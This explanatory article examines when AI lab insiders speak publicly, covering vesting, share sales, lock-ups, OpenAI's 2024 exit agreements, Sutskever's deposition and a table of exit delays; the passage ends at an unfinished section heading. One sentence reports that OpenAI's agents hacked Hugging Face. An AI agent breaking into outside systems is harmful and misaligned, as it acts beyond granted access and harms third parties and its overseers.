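# When AI Lab Insiders Speak: Equity, Share Sales, Lawsuits, Books and the Reliability of Late Accounts

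## Equity, exit contracts and court procedure: what the reader needs to know

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within a week agreed to bring him back. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a board member, had wanted the removal. Sutskever's sworn account of his reasons became public only in the autumn of 2025, after lawyers in a lawsuit had questioned him. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 gave their side publicly about a week later. Tech Times UK had reported their dismissal on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They posted it on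 Thursday 8 October, going by the dates in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, and OpenAI disputed it the next morning.

Both are insider accounts, meaning statements about a lab's conduct made in public, under oath or to a reporter by someone who has worked at the lab or sat on its board. Two intervals measure how late an account comes. The event delay is the time from an event to an insider's first public account of it. The exit delay is the time from an insider's departure to their first public account.

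Sutskever's dates show how event delay and exit delay can differ. The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025. The testimony was public by 2 November 2025, when *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) appeared. That makes the event delay just under two years and the exit delay about a year and a half. The event delay depends on a judgement about what counts as an account. Sutskever said within days of the removal that he regretted his part in it, and counting that remark would make the event delay far shorter. The figure here runs to the testimony, where he gave reasons, because regret alone does not explain why the board acted.

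For the three researchers, the event was their own exit, so both delays are about a week. People who speak while still employed have an event delay but no exit delay.

Several things can delay an insider's account. The insider may own shares that can't yet be sold, or may have signed an agreement to stay silent when leaving. A court may set the date of testimony. Books take years to write, and some people presumably just prefer to wait. Several of these reasons often apply to the same person at once, so it is risky to infer a motive from the date someone spoke. Delay also affects the evidence. Memory changes over two years, but documents can also surface in that time, and an opposing lawyer may get the chance to ask how the witness knows.

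### Shares as pay

AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early joiners will hold much more and recent hires much less.

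A grant is the company's promise of a given amount of equity. The employee earns the right to keep it gradually, on a timetable called the vesting schedule. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the first 25% of the grant vests after a year.

Suppose an engineer joins a lab with a grant of 4,800 shares that vest over four years, monthly after a one-year cliff. If the job ends in month eleven, the engineer keeps none of them. At month twelve, 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. Someone who leaves after eighteen months keeps 1,800 shares and normally forfeits the other 3,000.

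OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Without a cliff, the engineer who leaves in month eleven would keep 1,100 shares. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the company's reason, which was that new employees should "take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any equity.

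Vested shares in a private company are still not cash, because there is no exchange on which to sell them. A US company files a Form S-1 before it first sells stock to the public, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no public market for its Class A stock existed before the offering. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, explains that employees may also owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. Unsold equity is equity that has vested but that the holder has not yet turned into cash, and a person can hold a fortune in it for years while living on a salary.

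Staff, and sometimes former staff, can sell shares at a set price in a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Wilson reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Another followed that summer. In August the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* that OpenAI had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, slightly more than the $6.6 billion sold in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI bought these shares itself, whereas outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had been the buyers in earlier rounds.

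Employees sometimes choose to keep their equity when offered the chance to sell. Anthropic's staff share sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors were reportedly ready to spend. One possible explanation in the same report is that some employees expected to do better by waiting for a stock market listing.

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), creates a public market for the shares, but insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they may not sell, because selling many shares at once would push the price down. Vesting also continues after the listing. Standard prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley makes staff shares subject to both vesting restrictions and any lock-up agreement, so employees can sell only shares that have vested and are no longer locked up.

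Lock-ups traditionally end on a single day, about six months after the listing. Anthropic had been considering longer terms than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the staggered lock-up it chose. On the first day of trading, 18 November 2026, current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares in total, worth nearly $28 billion at that Friday's closing price. Further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with another 1.7 billion after the company reports its results for 2026. The rest can be sold in stages over the next year. Anthropic employees therefore have no single payout date that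 a reader could compare with the date of a public statement.

### Promises made on leaving

When staff join or leave, a lab may ask them to sign contracts that limit what they can say. Press coverage often fails to distinguish between two kinds of clause. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public facts. A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal the company's private information, but it allows general criticism.

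Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 shows the difference between a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, accused the company as he left of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". His criticism revealed no secret, so an ordinary confidentiality clause would not cover it, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid it. A former employee who told a friend that an unreleased model had done very well in tests would break a confidentiality clause, but not a non-disparagement clause, because the remark is praise.

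In the same month the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked some departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements linked to their shares. The agreements threatened vested equity, which people normally think of as already theirs. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Nondisclosure terms are standard at technology companies, the same report notes, but staff objected to the link between criticism and shares.

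Broad confidentiality clauses can still keep people quiet. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Under such an agreement, someone who knows of a risk only from internal documents can express general concern but can hardly explain what it is based on.

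### From complaint to trial

Lawsuits can produce accounts that people had not planned to give. An American civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations against the defendant and is normally public from the day it is filed. The case that produced Sutskever's testimony began this way in 2024, when Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

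The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available. Outsiders see little of it. The court can order people outside the lawsuit to take part, and a private promise of confidentiality does not generally excuse them from answering. The two sides fight over what the questions may cover. In Musk's case, a magistrate judge had to rule on whether the events of November 2023 were relevant, and the lawyers at Sutskever's deposition still disagreed about how much the ruling covered.

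That session was a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, with no judge present and every word recorded. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy of selected pages, gives a fair idea of the process. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Sutskever, and later OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pressed him on how he knew the things he had written about Altman in 2023. Sutskever's own lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, kept objecting to the form of the questions. Sutskever mostly answered anyway, because such an objection only reserves the point for a judge to decide later.

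An instruction not to answer is stronger than an objection, and the federal rules allow it only on narrow grounds, chiefly to protect confidential communication between lawyer and client. Agnolucci gave one on that ground when the questions turned to who held copies of a second memo. Molo also asked whether, on the weekend after Altman's removal, Sutskever was worried about losing his OpenAI equity, and Sutskever replied that he "was not concerned". When Molo asked what the equity was worth, Agnolucci instructed Sutskever not to give a number, and he did not.

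The rules also cap the time, normally at seven hours, and Agnolucci held the other side to that. (Sun wrote of nearly ten hours, which presumably includes the breaks.)

Deposition testimony usually becomes public only when one party attaches pages of it to a court filing. Under a court order, the parties can label material confidential, and Molo grumbled that Sutskever's side had marked the deposition session "highly confidential" from the start. The court may keep labeled pages under seal, meaning closed to the public, until a judge unseals them. Lawyers attach the pages they need for the argument at hand, so the public often gets only a selection. The published text of Sutskever's deposition jumps from page 132 to page 166, and from page 169 to page 300.

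At trial, witnesses normally give their evidence again in open court, where the other side can confront them with what they said at deposition. Musk's case went to trial in the federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever took the stand on 11 May and confirmed that he had written the 2023 memo about Altman, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, testified by video. Few civil cases reach trial, and testimony that is still confidential when a case settles or otherwise ends may never become public.

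## How long insiders have waited to speak

Most of the AI lab insiders for whom dates exist did not wait until their money was safe to speak. Several published a statement on their last day, and one did so two days before it. Sutskever testified about a year and a half after leaving OpenAI, and only because lawyers in someone else's lawsuit questioned him. A delay like that fits the common suspicion that insiders keep quiet while they have money at stake.

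Those dates are weaker evidence than they look, though, because people who never speak leave no date to collect.

### Speaking on the way out

Public resignation statements have become almost routine at AI labs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to TNW's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. That November, Ed Newton-Rex quit as head of audio at the generative AI company Stability AI, saying he could not see its use of copyrighted work as fair use. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, thought this was probably the most significant copyright protest by an AI company's employee up to then. Jan Leike made his remark about "shiny products" as he announced his resignation on X in May 2024, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

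Miles Brundage publicly explained his departure from OpenAI before he left. He advised the company's leadership on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. His post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, appeared on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. Meyer notes that Brundage listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts, so Altman knew about the post in advance.

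Two researchers left rival labs on Monday 9 February 2026, and both went public within two days. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his farewell letter on X the same day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, and by Wednesday she had a guest essay in The New York Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Newspaper essays take time to write and edit, so she presumably prepared hers before she resigned.

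Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, waited about three weeks after leaving OpenAI to write about it. Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, reports that French-Owen worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, and his blog post came out on 15 July. He had no quarrel with the company and said he wanted a fresh start.

Others waited a month or more. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 and, in a New York Times article on 23 October, the day of Brundage's post, accused it of breaking copyright law. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left OpenAI in late 2024 and called the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025).

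The delays are harder to determine for three researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026. Alex Turner resigned after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon, and the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) dates the news to 15 July. His essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes events starting in late January, when he still worked there, so his exit delay is under six months. Warnings from Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels reached the press on 15 September, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026). The Russian news site Life.ru gives a July departure date for Chughtai in *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026), but I would check that date before relying on it.

 

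*Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says Engels had "recently left". All three were in a different financial position from OpenAI staff, because shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, trade publicly and employees can sell them once they vest. If any of them delayed speaking, it was not because they had no market for their shares.

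### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". CBS News had interviewed him by 10 September for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).

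A month later CBS News carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning about AI in testimony. This is almost certainly Coxon. Axios had also called him that in September, and *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had confirmed he would testify before the New York City Council on 5 October. His account therefore dates from 8 September, and the October testimony repeated it.

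Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no equity in the company, because staff had to stay for six months before any vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticised OpenAI anyway. He published his post when he left Anthropic, which was at least four months after he left OpenAI.

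Calling Coxon a whistleblower overstates what he disclosed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

His post had more than 115 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before and asked why so many earlier warnings had not spread the same way. This may partly explain insiders' reputation for speaking late, since a reader who first notices them in September 2026 could easily think they had only just started.

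### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, so they did not choose when to leave, and they say they did not want the publicity. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Its version was public a week before theirs. On 5 October, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that none of them had commented, although a congressman had already said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

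In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues explained why they broke that silence. They wrote that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that "various versions of events" were going round. One rumour concerned a board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to cut back its work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had been examining an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Korbak had been its technical contact. These were all reasons to speak quickly, since a letter meant to protect OpenAI's work with METR would do little good two years later.

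Each also posted separately. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email, which she said was left over from a recruiting task.

OpenAI replied on the morning of 9 October. CBS News quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It gave no further details of what the three had done. Both sides had given their accounts very quickly, but that week the public had almost nothing to check them against.

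### Slow speakers and silent ones

Long exit delays are harder to find than short ones. Sutskever's is the clearest, and it ended under legal compulsion.

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and explained their reasons piecemeal, in interviews over the next few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still correcting the story in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why they had left. No court made the founders talk, and they were running a competitor, which gave them a commercial interest in how people understood the split. The table below leaves them out because their first account has no single date.

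It also leaves out Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. She wrote in her farewell message that she wanted time for her own exploration, which doesn't describe the company's conduct. Within a month of Murati's exit, Meyer recalled Fortune's report that Murati had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. That report covers her time at OpenAI, but it can't end her exit delay because it isn't her own account.

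Tom Cunningham's warning about OpenAI became public soon after he left, but through other people. He left the company's economic research team in September 2025 with a parting message to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Sources described the message to WIRED, and Cunningham declined to comment, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The story was out by mid-December, when eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) carried OpenAI's denial that it suppressed research. By then, more than two months after leaving, Cunningham had still given no public account himself.

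### Fifteen entries, from shortest delay to longest

The table lists length of service for people whose equity holdings are not public, since those who stayed for years had presumably vested some shares.

| Insider and lab | Left | First public account | Channel | Exit delay | Equity or service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | 25 Oct 2024 | 23 Oct 2024 | Own newsletter | Two days before exit | Over six years | Brundage |
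| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | 9 Feb 2026 | 9 Feb 2026 | Letter on X | None | Two and a half years | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | 8 Sept 2026 | Post on X | None | No Anthropic equity vested; held OpenAI equity | Mills |
| Ed Newton-Rex, Stability AI | Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 | Resignation statement | None, or days | Not public | Meyer |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | May 2024 | Posts on X | None, or days | Not public | Goldman |
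| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | 9 Feb 2026 | By 11 Feb 2026 | Newspaper essay | Two days at most | Two years | SiliconANGLE |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | About 1 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | Open letter | About a week | Not public | Forlini |
| Calvin French-Owen, OpenAI | June 2025 | 15 July 2025 | Blog post | About three weeks | Just over a year | Shibu |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | By 15 Sept 2026 | Public warning | About two months | Listed parent company | Life.ru |
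| Suchir Balaji, OpenAI | Aug 2024 | 23 Oct 2024 | Newspaper interview, blog | Two to three months | Nearly four years | Meyer |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Late 2024 | 27 Jan 2025 | Post on X | One to three months | Four years | Fortune |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | First half of 2026 or early July | By 15 July 2026 | Essay | Under six months | Listed parent company | OECD |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Shortly before Sept 2026 | By 15 Sept 2026 | Public warning | Unknown, probably short | Listed parent company | Hindustan Times |
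| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI | Sept 2025 | None by mid-Dec 2025 | Internal message, relayed by others | Over two months, still open | Not public | eWeek |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | By 2 Nov 2025 | Deposition | About a year and a half | Held equity, value not public | Earlier section |

Eight of the fifteen entries have an exit delay of about three weeks or less, so the median is at most about three weeks, whatever the missing dates are. The known dates do not show that insiders usually speak late.

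These cases don't show that insiders usually speak early, either. The list is a hand-picked set of well-known cases, not a random sample. It leans towards people who spoke quickly, because a resignation with a public statement is more likely to make the news than a quiet departure. Seven of the fifteen entries are for people who left in 2026, too recently to show a delay of even a year.

Exit delay also leaves out any silence before the exit, which can be long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and wished he had left then. Someone who worries for two years, then resigns and posts about it the same afternoon, has an exit delay of zero and an event delay of up to two years.

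### Counting the people who have not spoken

Suppose ten people have left a lab. Three spoke, after 1, 6 and 30 months, and seven have not. The three speakers waited about 12 months on average, but that figure leaves out the seven who have not spoken, so it doesn't show how long people leaving this lab typically wait. The median for all ten is the time by which half of them have spoken, and it has not been reached because only three have.

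Statisticians call the problem right-censoring. For anyone still silent on the day of the count, the data give only a minimum waiting time, but that minimum is still useful. If all ten people left exactly three years ago, each of the seven who are still silent has waited at least 36 months. Even if all seven spoke tomorrow, the average for the ten would be (37 + 7 × 36) / 10, or about 29 months, more than twice the speakers' average.

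People usually leave at different times, which complicates the sum. Say that four of the silent seven left only three months ago and the other three left three years ago. A standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts at each step only those who have been gone long enough to be informative:

- At month 1, one of ten people speaks, so 90% remain silent.
- By month 6 the four recent leavers have dropped out of the calculation, and one of the remaining five speaks. The silent share falls to 90% × 4/5, or 72%.
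- At month 30, one of the remaining four speaks, which leaves 72% × 3/4, or 54%.

An estimated 46% of leavers speak within 30 months, compared with 30% by a plain count (three in ten). Because the estimate is still below half, it doesn't give a median wait. The method also assumes that recent leavers will behave like earlier ones, which is doubtful for OpenAI, where the exit agreements and vesting rules changed between 2024 and 2025.

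The table has a worse problem than the invented example because it omits most of the leavers who stayed silent. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left, which implies about 14 departures. Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former colleague, had publicly criticised the company by then, though Saunders may not be one of the 14. On those numbers, perhaps one leaver in five had spoken within a few months. The true share could be higher, since others may have spoken without appearing in Goldman's article.

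Some of the fourteen may have stayed silent simply because they had no complaint, or none they thought worth a public fight. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of their reasons.

### Leaks by current staff

Employees who stay can get information out through reporters. On 2 October 2026 the news site Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a story based on internal OpenAI Slack messages. The story begins on 1 June, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave staff a preview of a company blog post, which makes the event delay four months. Only people inside the company could normally read the Slack messages, so the source was presumably an employee at the time.

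The leak came out fairly soon after the events, at four months, and included the words that people had used at the time. A same-day resignation post is faster, but its delay is counted from the person's exit, not from the events it describes. WIRED's story about Cunningham also drew on messages from the time. Its reporters saw Kwon's Slack reply to the concerns about economic research, which eWeek quotes. Anonymous sources also supplied the claim that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of the GPT-4o model before its launch in May 2024. Meyer repeated the claim that October, so it was public within about five months of the launch.

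A weakness of leaked messages is that the leaker picks them and readers can't see the rest. Readers also usually don't know who the leaker is or what that person wants. Leaking is risky too. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise the matter internally, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. Korbak and his two colleagues took care to deny that they were behind a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

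Some current staff speak under their own names. In July 2026, by the count Willison quotes, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so signing was hardly an act of dissent. The letter is also about policy and does not describe what happened inside any lab.

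### What quick and slow accounts contain

Most of the quick accounts give reasons for leaving and general criticism, nearly all of which a confidentiality clause would allow. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He said he had already told executives and the board what he thought the gaps were, but he did not list them publicly. When he discussed companies that cut corners on safety, he said he did not mean OpenAI in particular. Sharma warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. Common Dreams reproduced passages in which Coxon urged lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like.

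Sutskever's testimony is much more specific, because it concerns a dated event and a memo he wrote at the time. But he is the only person in the table who waited very long to speak, and he was answering questions under oath, so we can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being questioned. A deposition a month after Altman's removal might have produced the same documents and fresher recollections.

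Some insiders who spoke up early were also specific. French-Owen's post gave more detail about OpenAI's internal culture than Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, had seen anywhere else. Very little of the post was accusatory, which presumably made it easier to publish. Balaji did make a specific accusation, which he argued largely from copyright law and his own mathematical reasoning.

Turner came closest to combining the speed of early accounts with the detail of later ones. His essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, names senior people at Google, describes his attempts to stop the Pentagon contract, and follows events over several months. He promises never to quote anyone's private words without permission, and admits that this meant leaving out material that would have supported his case. "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly," he tells the reader.

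## Vested equity and exit agreements

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he could write that the company was not ready for AGI and still keep his equity. If he had left six months earlier, OpenAI's standard exit contract would probably have made him choose between publishing that statement and keeping the equity he had earned over six years.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a holding company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the papers that governed those units and published two stories about them in May 2024. Until then, someone who left with vested units went through roughly these steps:

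1. OpenAI sent a letter telling the leaver to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep the units.
2. The release itself often came with a shorter deadline. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.
3. By signing, the leaver promised never to criticise OpenAI, for life, and never to mention that the agreement existed.
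4. A leaver who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all vested equity. Willison (2024) quotes the passage of Piper's first story, from 17 May, that set out this threat.

A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that happened during the job. Companies often pay severance to departing employees who sign one. OpenAI instead offered equity that the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

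*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the exit agreement. Departing employees agreed not to criticize OpenAI or interfere with its relationships with staff, investors and suppliers, and accepted liability for all the damage a breach might cause. The post interpreted the interference clause as covering almost anything that could lower OpenAI's value, perhaps even work on regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and a later note on the post says he may be right. Under either interpretation, a critic could in principle owe more than their equity was worth, because the liability had no upper limit.

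Some departing employees pushed back. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that quotes Piper's second story, describes one who declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then switched from warning him that it could cancel his units to warning him that it could prevent him from selling them.

OpenAI did not threaten departing employees' equity in its first years. A former employee who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and gave no equity, commented on the LessWrong post that their agreement had a non-disparagement promise but nothing about shares.

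The secrecy clause was the most damaging term for anyone counting insider accounts. Former employees who had signed could not explain their silence, so outsiders could easily assume they had no complaint.

### Altman's reply and the signatures

Altman responded on X the day after Piper's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit papers, because "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called the episode embarrassing.

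Piper's second story, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that Altman had not known. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice-president of people, had signed a letter containing the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the secrecy and non-disparagement terms. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the company sweeping powers over staff equity.

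Altman may have signed without reading those passages, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. But three other executives had signed papers that put the policy into practice, so someone senior had very likely seen the clause.

His statement that nobody lost equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how many people the threat silenced, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works.

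### The release of 23 May 2024

OpenAI withdrew the threat the next day, though people with mutual clauses stayed bound by them. Bloomberg News reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and quoted Kwon as saying the company was "sorry for the distress this has caused".

That exception may matter a good deal for the insiders who spoke late. Piper wrote in an online discussion soon afterwards that she was confident OpenAI had released almost everyone else, and that the people with mutual clauses included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. If so, Sutskever still had a contractual reason to stay quiet after May 2024, however he felt about his equity. The clause would not have excused him from answering questions at his deposition.

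Other former staff were unsure where they stood. Some received an email stating that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. Another former employee received an email that released them only from the promises not to criticise the company and not to poach its staff. That person noticed that they could now criticise OpenAI but still could not reveal that an agreement had ever stopped them. They wrote to the company's HR department for permission to reveal it, and got it.

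The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but by the start of June only five of them had publicly reported a release. As a workaround, the post proposed that former staff who were free to criticise OpenAI say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. It called this a canary, after "warrant canaries", notices in which companies state that they have never received a secret government order for customer data and which they take down if they receive one.

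### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI since 2022, resigned without signing the exit agreement. He explained his decision in a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c. The confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined still bound him, but he took on no new obligations when he left. He found the equity he had given up hard to value, but guessed it was at least 85% or so of his family's net worth. TIME later valued the equity at about $2 million.

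He gave up what he then believed was most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He had no definite plan to do so at that point, wasn't sure what he would say, and admitted to being "a bit scared of media attention".

Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his equity by refusing to sign. TIME wrote that the clause would have cost him the equity, while 80,000 Hours, introducing a later interview, described him only as "risking" it. The second description fits what happened. OpenAI's message of 23 May also covered people who had refused to sign, and Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he had kept his units. simeon_c wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" the units, which suggests that OpenAI had taken them, but OpenAI has always denied cancelling anyone's.

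Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence of sincerity because he was willing to lose his vested equity before anyone knew that OpenAI would back down. Refusing also left him free to talk about the agreement, which those who had signed it could not do. simeon_c thought it plausible that Kokotajlo's comments in the thread had given Piper her first hints, but had no confirmation from her.

### "A Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

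Kokotajlo helped organise *A Right to Warn*, the open letter of 4 June 2024. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would support a culture of open criticism. The last principle went furthest, asking companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising their concerns had failed.

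OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle twelve days earlier. The fourth principle concerned the remaining confidentiality clauses, which limited what the signatories could say in public that week. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's broad charge to The New York Times that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first" to reach AGI.

In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts in a letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, the Washington Post reported. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and had required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who report possible securities violations to the agency.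 OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

### Exit terms at other labs

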